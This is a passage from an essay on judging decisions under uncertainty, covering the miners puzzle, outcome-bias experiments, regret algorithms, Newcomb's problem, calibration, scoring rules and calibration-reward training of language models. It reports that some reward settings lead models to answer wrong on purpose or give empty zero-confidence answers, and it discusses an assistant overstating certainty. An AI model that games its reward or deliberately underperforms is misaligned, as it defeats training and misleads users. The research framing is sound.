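The last column treats the two locations as equally likely. Blocking neither saves the most in expectation unless the probability of one location exceeds 0.9. Kolodny and MacFarlane take it as obvious that the rescuers ought to block neither. Yet blocking neither is certainly not the act with the best actual result, because one of the other two would save all ten. Muñoz and Spencer, in *Knowledge of Objective 'Oughts'*, describe this as a case in which people subjectively ought to do what they know is objectively wrong.

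Moore's answer to ordinary uncertainty was that we may be justified in saying we ought to do something, even if the claim later proves false, provided it was very probably true when we made it. As Kolodny and MacFarlane point out, this doesn't help the rescuers, since the probability that blocking neither shaft is the best act is zero.

They think Moore's answer fails in simpler cases too. A driver approaching a blind intersection on a country road may be nearly certain that no car is coming, so speeding through would very probably turn out best, but the driver still shouldn't do it. If the danger were a mud puddle instead of a collision, speeding through might be reasonable, even with the same probabilities and the same ranking of outcomes. They quote the philosopher Allan Gibbard, who says that objective "oughts" only rank the options, whereas a choice under uncertainty also depends on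 how much better one outcome is than another. For the same reason, OpenAI's ranking of five kinds of answer didn't settle which one the assistant should choose.

Andrić (2013), in *The Case of the Miners*, argues that rescuers who blocked shaft A and happened to save all ten miners would still have acted wrongly, because they exposed the miners to an irresponsible risk. He contrasts the rescuers with Oedipus, who judges that he acted wrongly once he learns that the man he killed and the woman he married were his parents. Rescuers who left both shafts open would not conclude that they had acted wrongly on learning that the miners were in A. Andrić grants that saving all ten would have been the best outcome, but denies that the rescuers ought to have tried for it.

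### The objectivist's reply

Objectivists can reply that wrongness comes in degrees. Richard Yetter Chappell reports in *What's at Stake in the Objective/Subjective Wrongness Debate?* (2021) that Graham thinks conscientious rescuers would choose the "minorly wrong" safe option to avoid risking a much graver wrong. Suppose we measure an act's wrongness by how many fewer miners it saves than the best act would have. Blocking neither shaft falls short by one for certain, while blocking A falls short by zero or ten, which averages five. Rescuers who want to do the least wrong on average will therefore leave both shafts open.

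This answers the case, but it leaves little for objectivists and their opponents to disagree about when someone has to choose. Chappell thinks both sides should accept that conscientious people ultimately care about something objective that comes in degrees, and that they pursue it by doing what their evidence favors. He doubts that this is wrongness, because people could avoid future wrongdoing by making themselves so incompetent that morality required very little of them, and no conscientious person would want that. He suggests that conscientious people care about how good their available acts are, and would regret losing a good option even if its loss made wrongdoing less likely.

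The evidence-relative view has its own difficulty with advice. Suppose someone who knows that the miners are in shaft A tells the rescuers, "No, you ought to block A." If "ought" meant "best given the rescuers' evidence", this would be false, and the adviser wouldn't be disagreeing with them. Kolodny and MacFarlane find both consequences implausible. To answer the reply that the adviser has switched to the objective sense, they describe another adviser, who doesn't know where the miners are but knows more about water. This adviser knows that if the rescuers leave both shafts open, a clay wall will collapse, sealing A and flooding B. Blocking A would guarantee that nine survive, so the adviser recommends it. But it isn't the best act given all the facts, because some other act would save all ten, and it isn't the best act given what the rescuers know.

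An assistant often has better information than the user it advises, though far from all the facts. It may have a database the user has never seen but lack the user's medical records. Its advice should reflect the information it has.

Judging people by their evidence doesn't entirely remove luck either. *The Fragile Estate* (Srinivasan 2013) defends an argument about a person who warms up very slowly, from freezing at dawn to hot at noon. Near the point where she stops feeling cold, she can be cold without being in a position to know it, because she would still be disposed to believe she was cold a moment later, when she no longer was. If people can fail to know even this about themselves, they can also unknowingly break a rule about how to respond to their own experience. Srinivasan concludes that any rule can be broken blamelessly, and that doing well sometimes matters more than having done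 one's best.

### When a result is evidence about the decision

People often judge decisions by their results even when they know everything the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, gave people descriptions of decisions, including the relevant probabilities and the outcome. In one, a physician decides on a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but that kills 8% of patients. The operation succeeded in some versions and killed the man in others. Participants rated the quality of the thinking behind the decision. In the last two experiments, they also rated the physician's competence or their willingness to let the decision-maker choose for them.

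| Participants | What they judged | Difference between good and bad results |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 15 medical decisions, rated from −3 to 3 | 0.70 |
| 41 | 12 medical decisions, rated from −30 to 30 | 3.5 to 5.0, depending on the type of case |
| 40 | 16 choices between sums of money, rated from −30 to 30 | 9.9 |
| 29 | 12 decisions by physicians, rated from −30 to 30 | 2.9 |
| 111 | Another student's two choices between decks of cards | After wins, 18 became more willing to let the student choose and 1 less; after losses, 5 more and 20 less |

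In the first experiment, participants gave the successful version the higher rating in 44% of matched pairs and the lower rating in 9%. Some said they had remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which would have made the effect smaller. Baron and Hershey asked the last eight participants whether they should take outcomes into account. Seven said no, but their ratings still showed the bias.

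The third experiment used gambles because participants might have suspected that a real physician knew more than the description mentioned. A man could choose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. When he gambled, the average rating of his thinking was 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Even when he took the $200, the rating depended on how the gamble would have turned out. It was 15.1 if he would have lost and 9.3 if he would have won.

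In the card experiment, each participant read about only one outcome. For half the participants, the imagined student first drew from a mystery deck with an unknown share of red cards, where red won $20, and then switched to an ordinary deck. Switching made more sense after a loss, since a black card suggests that the mystery deck has fewer red ones, but participants trusted the winner more. After a win, 13 participants became more willing to let the student choose and 1 became less willing, while after a loss, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

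*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart-operation part of the first experiment online with 692 people, using an analysis plan published in advance. Each person saw either a success or a failure, so nobody could copy an earlier rating. Ratings of the two differed by 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, compared with 0.21 to 0.53 in the original. Among people who said that outcomes shouldn't count, the difference was still 0.64.

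It can still be reasonable to learn from results, usually because the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. Baron and Hershey were careful to remove that reason. Suppose half of a clinic's decisions are careful and lead to harm 5% of the time, and the other half are careless and lead to harm 20% of the time. If we know only that a patient came to harm, the probability that the decision was careless rises from 0.5 to 0.8. If we know only that the patient came to no harm, it falls to about 0.46. But if we have already read the full record and seen that the decision was careful, the harm doesn't change our assessment of it.

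In *Judgment by Outcomes*, Lipshitz (1995) responded to a later article in which Hershey and Baron argued that research had not shown this habit to be a bias. He accused them of a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent, the fallacy of concluding that a decision was bad because bad decisions lead to bad results and the result was bad. In the clinic, however, the inference is sound because it yields only a probability and because harm is four times as common after careless decisions as after careful ones. It would fail if both kinds of decision led to harm equally often.

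People can also learn about the world from results and make better decisions later. Drawing a red card from the mystery deck is some evidence that the deck contains many red cards, but drawing one from an ordinary deck gives no information about the next draw if the card is put back and the deck is reshuffled. A long record of results is usually much better evidence about a method than one result, though it can take many resolved questions to tell skill from luck.

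### Regret over many decisions

Computer scientists use regret to apply the results standard to a series of decisions. An assistant's regret is its total loss minus the total loss of the best alternative in a fixed set. Researchers often call these alternatives experts or advisers. In each round, every adviser makes a recommendation and then incurs a loss from 0 for the best possible result to 1 for the worst. If the assistant loses 420 in total over 1,000 rounds and the best adviser loses 400, the assistant's regret is 20.

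Hedge, an algorithm that Yoav Freund and Robert Schapire introduced in the 1990s, keeps regret low without any assumptions about how likely various losses are. Every adviser starts with a weight of 1. In each round, Hedge picks an adviser at random, with chances proportional to the weights, and follows the recommendation. Once it has every adviser's loss for the round, it multiplies each weight by e^(−η × loss), where η is a learning rate set in advance. With 1,000 rounds and 10 advisers, a good rate is about 0.136. An adviser with a loss of 1 then keeps 87% of its weight, while one with no loss keeps all of it.

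The random choice protects Hedge from an opponent who knows how it works. If a program always followed the adviser with the highest weight, the opponent could make that adviser fail every round and let the others succeed. Over 1,000 rounds, the program would lose 1,000 times, while the best of the ten advisers would lose at most 100 times. An opponent who has to fix the losses before the random draw can't do this to Hedge.

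For T rounds and N advisers, Hedge's expected regret is at most the square root of (T/2) ln N. The proof tracks the advisers' total weight, which starts at N. In a round where Hedge's expected loss is ℓ, the total falls to at most e^(−ηℓ + η²/8) times its previous value, where η is the learning rate, so large losses for Hedge would shrink the total quickly. But the total can't fall below the weight of the best adviser, which is e^(−ηL), where L is that adviser's total loss. Together, these facts imply that regret is at most (ln N)/η + ηT/8. The first term is large if Hedge learns too slowly, and the second is large if single rounds change the weights too much. At the best learning rate, with 1,000 rounds and 10 advisers, each term is about 17, so regret is at most about 34, or 0.034 per round. Over 10,000 rounds, it would be at most about 107, or 0.011 per round.

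This answers part of the objection that results depend on luck. Even if the losses follow no stable pattern, or an opponent chooses them, Hedge will do nearly as well in expectation as the best adviser. It also requires no prior over the possible patterns of losses. Multiplying the weights and comparing them looks a little like conditionalization, but the weights needn't be credences.

The guarantee is only as good as the advisers. If the best of them loses 900 out of 1,000, Hedge may lose 934 and still satisfy it. Someone could add better advisers, and the bound grows slowly as the list gets longer, reaching only about 59 with 1,000 advisers. But no algorithm can compare itself with a method that nobody put on the list. (Bounded optimality, which compares a program with every program its machine could run, sets a much more demanding standard.)

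The harm that each unit of loss represents also matters. If a loss of 1 stands for a fatal interaction between medicines, a regret of 34 could mean 34 more deaths than under the best adviser, and no hospital would accept that for the sake of learning. Hedge also requires data on how every adviser would have done. When a user calls the pharmacist and takes neither medicine, nobody may ever learn whether the pair would have harmed them. Related algorithms can work with less feedback, but their guarantees are weaker.

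### Newcomb's problem

Regret compares the advisers on the losses that actually occurred. It doesn't account for how a different way of choosing might have changed the situations the assistant faced. Newcomb's problem, which Yudkowsky says inspired his slogan, shows how much this can matter.

A being called Omega offers you two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains $1,000,000 if Omega predicted that you would take only box B, and nothing otherwise. Omega has already made its prediction and left, and it has been right 99 times out of 100. You can take both boxes or only box B.

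Whatever is in box B, taking both boxes gets you $1,000 more than taking only B. Yudkowsky describes this as the dominant argument in philosophy and decision theory. But if Omega is equally accurate about both kinds of people, those who take only B receive $990,000 on average, while those who take both receive $11,000. The first comparison is between the results of acts when the contents of box B are held fixed, while the second is between the results of policies, which Omega's prediction takes into account.

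If we measure regret with the contents held fixed, the poorer player scores better. After 100 games, someone who always took only B would have about $99 million and a regret of $100,000, because taking both would have added $1,000 each time. Someone who always took both would have about $1.1 million and no regret.

Defenders of taking both boxes reply that Omega rewards a certain type of person, and that once it has filled the boxes, nobody can gain by leaving $1,000 behind. Yudkowsky thinks that people who predictably end up poorer should question their idea of a reasonable choice instead of complaining about the rewards. One of his readers illustrated a limit to defining "rational" as "whatever wins" by imagining an Omega that fills box B if and only if you are irrational. Under that definition, the offer makes no sense, because any way of winning the million would count as rational and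 so leave the box empty. In Newcomb's original problem, Omega responds only to your choice, so any method of reasoning could lead you to take the box with the million.

A single act can also have different results from a policy of acting that way when no being predicts choices. Suppose an assistant has a credence of 0.97 that two medicines are safe together and tells an anxious user that they certainly are. The user will probably be reassured and come to no harm, so this one exaggeration may well have a better result than an honest answer. If the assistant did this as a policy, and about 97% of such pairs were safe, about three in every hundred users would take a harmful pair after hearing that it was certainly safe. Other users would learn that the assistant's "certainly" meant little, so an honest assurance would no longer help them.

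## The view that calibrated probabilities are what counts

On the view that calibration is what counts, a system handles uncertainty well when its stated probabilities match how often the predicted outcomes occur, and the user decides how to act on them. If the assistant had told its users 97% instead of "certainly", each of them could have decided whether that was safe enough.

### One forecast for users with different stakes

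An assistant rarely knows what is at stake for the person asking. In the medicines example, relief was worth 10 and a call to the pharmacist 5. A user who valued a harmful interaction at −100 needed a probability of safety above about 0.95 to take both medicines. A user who risked only drowsiness, valued at −2, would need a probability above about 0.58.

Suppose the assistant gives a probability of 0.9 that each of 100 pairs of medicines is safe, and 90 of them are. For the first user, taking all 100 would be worth 90 × 10 − 10 × 100 = −100 in total, while calling every time would be worth 500. For the second user, taking them all would be worth 880, and calling every time 500. Given a probability of 0.9, the first user calls and the second takes the medicines, which is the better choice for each. If the assistant understated the probability as 0.5 to protect the first user, the second would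 call every time and end up with 380 less.

A user who always takes the best act given calibrated forecasts could not have gained by any fixed remapping of their choices, such as "whenever the forecast led me to call, take the medicines instead". Exactly 90% of the pairs given a probability of 0.9 are safe, so the average result of any act over those pairs equals its expected utility at 0.9. The user already chose the act with the highest expected utility, so no other act would have done better over those pairs. The same is true for every other stated probability, and a remapping only replaces one act with another among pairs given the same probability. This holds for the outcomes that actually occurred, whatever the user's stakes. Hedge's guarantee was weaker because it compared the assistant only with following one adviser throughout.

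Forecasts are never exactly calibrated in practice. *U-Calibration* (Kleinberg, Paes Leme and colleagues, 2023) gives an upper limit on how much these errors can hurt a user. The limit depends on the gap, for each stated probability, between the number of events it implied and the number that happened. If 85 of 100 pairs given 0.9 are safe, for example, the gap is 5. The total gap is the sum over all stated probabilities. The comparison is between a user who follows the forecasts and one who always assumes the base rate, the overall frequency of the event. When payoffs lie between −1 and 1, the first user can fall behind the second by at most four times the total gap.

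Kleinberg and colleagues also show that calibration isn't necessary for this protection. Suppose it rains on half of all days, and a forecaster states slightly more than 0.5 on each wet day and slightly less on each dry day, never using the same number twice. The observed frequency of rain for each number is then 0 or 1, so the calibration error is very large, yet no user does worse than with a constant forecast of 0.5. They therefore define the U-calibration error as the most that any user with payoffs in this range would have gained by assuming the base rate throughout. Over T forecasts, a forecaster can keep this error to the order of T^0.5, whereas in the worst case calibration error must grow at least as fast as T^0.528. However, U-calibration gives a weaker guarantee, because users could not have gained much by sticking to one act but might have gained by a remapping.

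### Calibration without discrimination

Suppose it rains on 50 of 100 days. One forecaster says 0.5 every day. Another says 0.9 on 50 days, 45 of which are wet, and 0.1 on the other 50, of which 5 are wet. Both are perfectly calibrated, but they are not equally useful to a market trader who earns 100 by opening a stall on a dry day and loses 100 by opening on a wet one. The first forecaster's predictions don't help the trader choose which days to open, and opening every day earns a total of 0, the same as never opening. By opening only when the second forecaster says 0.1, the trader earns 45 × 100 − 5 × 100 = 4,000.

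The Brier score registers the difference, at 0.25 for the first forecaster and 0.09 for the second. If an event happens with frequency f on the days given probability p, the average squared gap on those days is f(1 − p)² + (1 − f)p², which equals (p − f)² + f(1 − f). The first term is the calibration error. The second is small when the forecaster has picked out days that are nearly all wet or nearly all dry. In 1973, the meteorologist Allan Murphy published a split that makes this second part easier to read:

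Brier score = calibration error − discrimination + base rate × (1 − base rate)

Discrimination is the average squared gap between the frequency in each group of days and the overall base rate. The last term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 for every forecaster. The table adds two forecasters who sort the days as well as the second forecaster but assign them different probabilities.

| Stated on the 50 wetter days | Stated on the 50 drier days | Calibration error | Discrimination | Brier score |
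|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.16 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.73 |

The last forecaster has the worst score, but the forecasts would be easy to correct. Anyone with a record of them could read 0.1 as 0.9 and 0.9 as 0.1. Relabeling can't help the forecaster who always says 0.5, because that forecast is the same on wet and dry days.

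Defenders of calibration can answer that a forecaster should be calibrated first and then discriminate as well as possible. This ranks the second forecaster first, but it also ranks the one who always says 0.5 above the one who says 1 and 0. The trader would earn 4,000 by using the forecasts of 1 and 0 and nothing by using the constant 0.5, so it is hard to justify strict priority for calibration on the grounds that it is useful to users.

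### Scoring rules and the errors they count

Proper scoring rules reward both calibration and discrimination. A scoring rule assigns a penalty based on the stated probability and the outcome. It is proper if a forecaster minimizes its expected penalty by stating the probability it actually holds, and strictly proper if stating any other probability gives a higher expected penalty. The accuracy argument for coherence needed such a rule.

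The algebra above also proves that the Brier score is strictly proper. A forecaster who has credence q and states p expects a penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The choice of p affects only the first term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. A forecaster with a credence of 0.7 therefore expects a penalty of 0.21 from saying 0.7 and 0.30 from saying 1.

There are infinitely many proper rules. One is the logarithmic score, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened. It penalizes misplaced certainty much more severely than the Brier score does. The forecaster who says 1 and 0 has a better Brier score than the one who always says 0.5, but is wrong on ten days and so has an infinite logarithmic penalty. The forecaster who always says 0.5 has a logarithmic penalty of about 0.69 a day.

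Proper scoring rules differ in how much weight they give to users who act at different probabilities. Suppose each user of a rain forecast takes a precaution when the stated probability exceeds a threshold t. We can scale each user's losses so that a needless precaution counts as t and getting caught in the rain counts as 1 − t, which makes t the right threshold. In 1989, the statistician Mark Schervish showed that, under mild conditions, every proper scoring rule is a weighted total of these users' losses over all thresholds from 0 to 1.

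The Brier score gives every threshold the same weight, 2. If the forecaster says 0.7 and it stays dry, every user with a threshold below 0.7 took a needless precaution. Twice the sum of their costs, the integral of 2t from 0 to 0.7, is 0.49. If it rains, the users with thresholds above 0.7 get wet, and twice the sum of their costs is 0.09. These are the Brier scores for a forecast of 0.7.

The logarithmic score weights each threshold t by 1/(t(1 − t)), which is 4 at a threshold of 0.5 and about 101 at 0.99. The user who needs 0.95 before taking two medicines therefore counts more than five times as much as the one who needs 0.58. The choice of scoring rule determines whose errors matter most, and it can't be settled by probability theory alone. A hospital whose patients mostly face grave risks and a weather service whose readers mostly want to know whether to carry an umbrella have reason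 to prefer different rules.

A score averages over users, so a forecaster can improve it while making some users worse off. In an example from Kleinberg and colleagues, it rains on half of 100 days, and a forecaster always states a probability of 0 or 1 and is right on 80% of both the wet and the dry days. Its Brier score is 0.20, better than the 0.25 from saying 0.5 every day. One user bets each day on either rain or dry weather. A bet on rain wins 0.9 or loses 0.1, and a bet on dry weather wins 0.1 or loses 0.9, so the user should bet on rain whenever its probability exceeds 0.1. Betting on rain every day earns 40 in total, but following the forecaster earns only 30, because it gives rain a probability of 0 on ten of the wet days. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the same problem arises under every bounded proper rule. Calibrated forecasts avoid it, which is the best reason to care about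 calibration separately from the score.

### What a forecaster can know about its own calibration

A forecaster cannot check its own calibration by reflection, as a theorem that the statistician Philip Dawid published in 1982 shows. If a forecaster has coherent credences, conditionalizes, and learns each day's weather before making the next forecast, it must assign probability 1 to being calibrated in the long run. If it expected rain on only half of the days to which it gives 70%, it would give those days 50% instead. By its own credences, the expected gap between outcome and forecast is zero each day, so the gaps must average out to zero over an endless run. The forecaster must be equally certain of being calibrated on any endless selection of days that it picks by a rule using only past information, such as all days that follow a wet day.

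This certainty may be badly wrong. If events that a coherent forecaster gave a 70% chance have happened only half the time for years, the forecaster must still be certain that its probabilities will match the observed frequencies in the end. That certainty follows from its coherence and is not evidence about the weather.

David Oakes proved in 1985 that no prior guarantees calibrated forecasts for every possible sequence of outcomes. Take any fixed rule that turns past weather into a forecast, and suppose it rains whenever the rule gives a probability below 0.5 and stays dry otherwise. Every stated probability then differs from the observed frequency of rain by at least 0.5. Real weather doesn't depend on forecasts in this way, but a forecaster who rules such patterns out is relying on an assumption about the world that doesn't follow from coherence.

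### Calibration without knowledge

In 1998, Dean Foster and Rakesh Vohra proved that a forecaster can avoid this problem by randomizing, as Hedge did against its opponent. As long as the weather can't depend on the random draw, a randomizing forecaster can become calibrated in the long run on any sequence of wet and dry days, even without a barometer or a theory of weather.

In a simple version of the method, which Foster published a year later, the forecaster divides the probability scale into ten ranges and each day states the midpoint of one of them. The forecaster records how often it rained on the days each range was used. If some range has no record yet, or has a record that fits, such as rain on 64% of the days given 60–70%, the forecaster uses that range. Otherwise, every range has been too low or too high. The bottom range can't have been too high and the top range can't have been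 too low, so somewhere on the scale a range that has been too low is directly below one that has been too high. For example, it may have rained on more than 70% of the days given 60–70% and on fewer than 70% of the days given 70–80%.

The forecaster then chooses between the two neighbors at random, with the odds set so that the expected improvement in one record offsets the expected damage to the other, whether the next day is wet or dry. Errors still accumulate, but only roughly in proportion to the square root of the number of days. As a share of all the days, they shrink toward zero, and the only inaccuracy left comes from the width of the ranges.

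A good calibration record is therefore weak evidence that a forecaster knows anything about its subject. Users who follow such a forecaster could not have gained much by consistently replacing one choice with another, but that guarantee has little value when the forecasts are the same on rainy days as on dry ones. For example, a trader who stays closed because the forecast is a 50% chance of rain every day earns nothing, even though opening every day would have been no better.

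Defenders of calibration can reasonably reply that it should be required within subgroups as well as overall. Suppose an assistant gives each of 1,000 pairs of medicines a 90% chance of being safe to take together, and 900 of them are safe. If 200 of the pairs include a blood thinner and only 140 of those are safe, the assistant is calibrated overall but overstates safety for people on blood thinners. It also understates safety for everyone else, because 760 of the other 800 pairs are safe. To be calibrated in both groups, it has to give 70% for pairs with a blood thinner and 95% for the rest, which improves its Brier score from 0.09 to 0.08.

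Hébert-Johnson and colleagues developed this idea in 2018 under the name multicalibration, with fairness between groups of people as a main application. A forecaster can reach it by repeatedly finding a group whose outcomes don't match a stated probability and shifting the forecasts for that group. Each sizable shift lowers the Brier score by at least a fixed amount, so the process has to end. Kleinberg and colleagues note that other researchers have since used multicalibrated forecasts to build predictors that do well under many loss functions at once, compared with a chosen class of other predictors.

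The requirement forces a forecaster to distinguish between groups with different frequencies, which greatly weakens the 0.5 example. But someone has to choose the groups. If the list leaves out people who take blood thinners, the assistant can pass every test and still mislead them. Adding more groups helps only while each contains enough cases to estimate a frequency. If every case is its own group, a forecaster can pass only by always giving 1 to what happens and 0 to what doesn't.

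### Training a language model with a Brier term

Developers often improve a language model's reasoning with reinforcement learning. The model attempts a question many times, a program gives each attempt a reward, and training makes the better-rewarded attempts more likely. The usual reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a well-founded answer. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had the model state a confidence q with each answer and subtracted the Brier penalty from the reward, a method they call RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). A right answer at q = 0.7 gets 1 − 0.09 = 0.91, and a wrong one gets −0.49.

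Damani and colleagues prove that a model rewarded 1 for a right answer, minus a Brier penalty on its stated confidence, does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. If that answer has probability p of being right and the model states p honestly, its expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p. Giving a surely wrong answer with a confidence of 0 avoids the penalty, but the reward is also 0. Under the logarithmic score, a surely wrong answer can be the better choice, because the penalty has no upper limit and can outweigh the reward for a right answer.

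In the main experiment, the researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with about seven billion parameters, on 20,000 questions adapted from the HotpotQA dataset. Each question came with eight paragraphs, two of which contained facts needed to answer it. The researchers removed one of these two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model often had to estimate how much information was missing. They then tested the model on HotpotQA and six other sets of questions. Calibration error here is the average gap between confidence and accuracy after sorting the answers into ten bands of confidence.

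| Method | HotpotQA: right answers | HotpotQA: calibration error | HotpotQA: Brier score | Six other sets: right answers | Six other sets: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to rate its answers | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.22 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
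| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.21 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

RLCR nearly removed the calibration error on HotpotQA while lowering accuracy by about one percentage point. It also reduced the Brier score from 0.37 to 0.21. Most of that drop came from calibration and little from telling good answers from bad ones, because a model that was right 62.1% of the time and assigned 62.1% confidence to every answer would have scored 0.235. The model trained with RLCR could still tell right answers from wrong ones to some extent. If we pick one right and one wrong answer at random, the chance that the right one had the higher confidence was 0.69. When the reward counted only right answers, it was 0.50, the same as guessing.

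Two of their other results show calibration without discrimination. When they trained a model on the Brier penalty alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, which made it perfectly calibrated with zero accuracy. On CommonsenseQA, another test set, the model trained only for right answers stated 85–100% confidence on nearly everything, and it seemed well calibrated because it happened to be right about 90% of the time.

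Damani and colleagues acknowledge that calibration error outside the training subject remained high in absolute terms. Models trained with RLCR, which rewards calibration, could also give mutually exclusive answers confidences that added up to more than 1. The training reduced this incoherence but did not eliminate it.

Later tests mostly confirm that RLCR improves calibration but differ on how much it reduces accuracy. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR to compare it with their own method. On AIME24, a set of hard competition problems, accuracy was 32.8% with RLCR and 40.0% with ordinary training, but the set has only 30 problems, so the gap amounts to about two of them. On a set of programming problems, accuracy was 26.7% with RLCR and 32.0% with ordinary training. Averaged over five sets of mathematics problems, the gap was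 much smaller, 56.5% against 57.4%. Their own method, which rewards reasoning and confidence separately, averaged 60.8%, with slightly better calibration than RLCR.

Their explanation of the steps by which a model learns to give the highest-earning answers is compatible with the proof in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, which concerns what those answers are. If a model's more confident attempts are more often right, a step that makes right answers more frequent also tends to raise its average confidence. An overconfident model needs to lower its confidence, so the goals of accuracy and calibration conflict during training even though they are compatible at the end.

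The weight on the Brier term also matters. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained three small models with various rewards. At RLCR's weight of 1, accuracy stayed close to that of ordinary training. Doubling the weight makes the expected reward p − 2p(1 − p), which is negative whenever p is below 0.5, so a model gets a higher expected reward by deliberately answering such questions incorrectly. On the hardest questions in a modified HotpotQA, Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy fell from 21% under ordinary training to under 10%. Its accuracy fell to nearly zero on a set of difficult math problems but barely changed on an easier set.

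Tan and colleagues also built rewards by weighting the confidence thresholds below which a model should decline to answer, much as Schervish's result would suggest. Some weightings left the models relatively overconfident and others relatively underconfident, even though an ideal learner would be calibrated under any strictly proper reward. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects which mistakes an imperfect learner still makes, as well as how much each mistake counts.

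RLCR can also fail to change a model's confidence. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar reward applied to Qwen3-14B for 437 steps. The average stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy varied between 69% and 81%. The researchers tuned these runs only lightly, which may partly explain the failure. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) gives another possible cause, that this kind of training learns only from confidence values the model already produces, so if a model never outputs 40%, the reward can't show that 40% would have been a better answer.

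The number a model states is also only one measure of its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues took the model trained for right answers and averaged the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer. On HotpotQA, this average separated right answers from wrong ones slightly better than RLCR's stated confidence (0.72 against 0.69), but its calibration error was 0.36. Dixon (2026) likewise found in *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* that, on text about economic data, probabilities derived from a model's choice of words did better than the ones it stated. Like the forecaster who mixed up 0.1 and 0.9, such measures provide useful information even though their numbers are wrong, and a record of past answers can be used to correct the numbers.

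## The view that the best method the system can run is what counts

Correcting a model's stated probabilities from a record of its past answers takes very little computing, but other improvements take more time or computing than a system has. The full review of a pair of medicines took a week, for example, so an assistant with ten seconds per question couldn't use it. Under the fourth standard, the assistant still handles uncertainty well if it uses the best method that its time and hardware permit, even if a slower or larger system would do better.

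People who hold this view usually start from the complaint that no real system can fully meet the Bayesian standard.

### Why the ideal is out of reach

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz gives an example in his textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*. Someone offers you £100 for naming the prime factors of 82,717 within ten seconds. The answer, 181 and 457, follows from simpler facts that you already know, so by the laws of probability you should be confident of it. (If a conclusion follows from two claims that each have a probability above 0.99, its probability must be above 0.98, since it can be false only if one of them is.) Most people would fail to win the money because they couldn't do the computation in time, even though they have all the evidence they need.

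Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016), in *Logical Induction*, distinguish this logical uncertainty from the empirical kind. If a computer's output depends on a coin toss you didn't see, you have to observe something to learn the output, but if it depends on whether the 87,653rd digit of π is odd or even, you could learn it by calculation alone. Probability theory can't represent logical uncertainty, as Fermat's Last Theorem showed. A coherent reasoner can't be less sure of a conclusion than of a claim that implies it, and every claim implies every mathematical truth. So if the digit is a 7, the reasoner must be at least as sure of that as it is that 1 + 1 = 2.

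More time wouldn't solve the problem entirely. Results that logicians proved in the 1930s imply that no program could assign coherent credences to every claim of arithmetic, however long it spent on each one.

Even without hard mathematics, the number of combinations of claims quickly becomes unmanageable. Schwarz imagines a robot with credences about only 50 logically independent claims. The credence in "A and B" doesn't follow from the credences in A and in B, so storing 50 numbers isn't enough. Without further assumptions, the robot has to store a probability for each of the 2^50 (about 1.1 quadrillion) combinations of true and false claims.

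Engineers reduce the number of probabilities needed by using Bayesian networks, which record only the direct dependencies between claims. In Schwarz's example, warm weather makes it more likely that a window is open and that people are out on the street, but once we know whether it is warm, learning whether the window is open doesn't change the probability that people are out. Five numbers instead of seven are then enough to describe the three claims. If each of the robot's 50 claims depended directly on at most two others, 200 numbers would be enough.

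A Bayesian network makes credences easy to store but not always easy to use. Gregory Cooper proved in 1990 that calculating probabilities from these networks is NP-hard in general. A method that was fast for every network would therefore also give a fast method for a large family of difficult puzzles, and most computer scientists believe that no such method exists. One of these puzzles is to determine whether any setting of a row of switches satisfies a long list of conditions. We can build a network in which a fair coin determines each switch and a claim is true exactly when all the conditions hold. The claim has a probability above zero if and only if some setting works. Estimating that probability to within a factor of two would be just as hard, because the estimate would still have to distinguish zero from a probability that, with 50 switches, could be as small as 1 in 2^50.

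Many networks are much easier than this, and engineers use approximations for the rest, such as having a robot look only a few steps ahead. But *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) points out that we can't expect probabilities calculated with limited resources to satisfy the laws of probability, because making them do so takes computation.

### Russell's four standards

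The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Devika Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, compared four standards of rationality that AI researchers might aim for.

| Standard | What the system does | A chess program that meets it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect rationality | At every instant, takes the act with the highest expected utility, given what it has observed | Never loses anything by thinking |
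| Calculative rationality | Eventually returns the act that was best when it started computing | Finds the right move, perhaps 10^50 times too late |
| Metalevel rationality | For each decision, carries out the best combination of computations and act | Examines only the positions that are worth the time |
| Bounded optimality | Runs the program with the best expected results among those its machine can run | Scores as well as any program on that machine could |

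No real system is perfectly rational outside trivial environments, since choosing an act takes time. Russell and Subramanian thought that AI research had mostly aimed at calculative rationality and then tried to speed up the resulting programs. A calculatively rational program can be useless, however, because a chess player who finds the best move after the clock has run out still loses. They argued for bounded optimality instead, and defined the best program as

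l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

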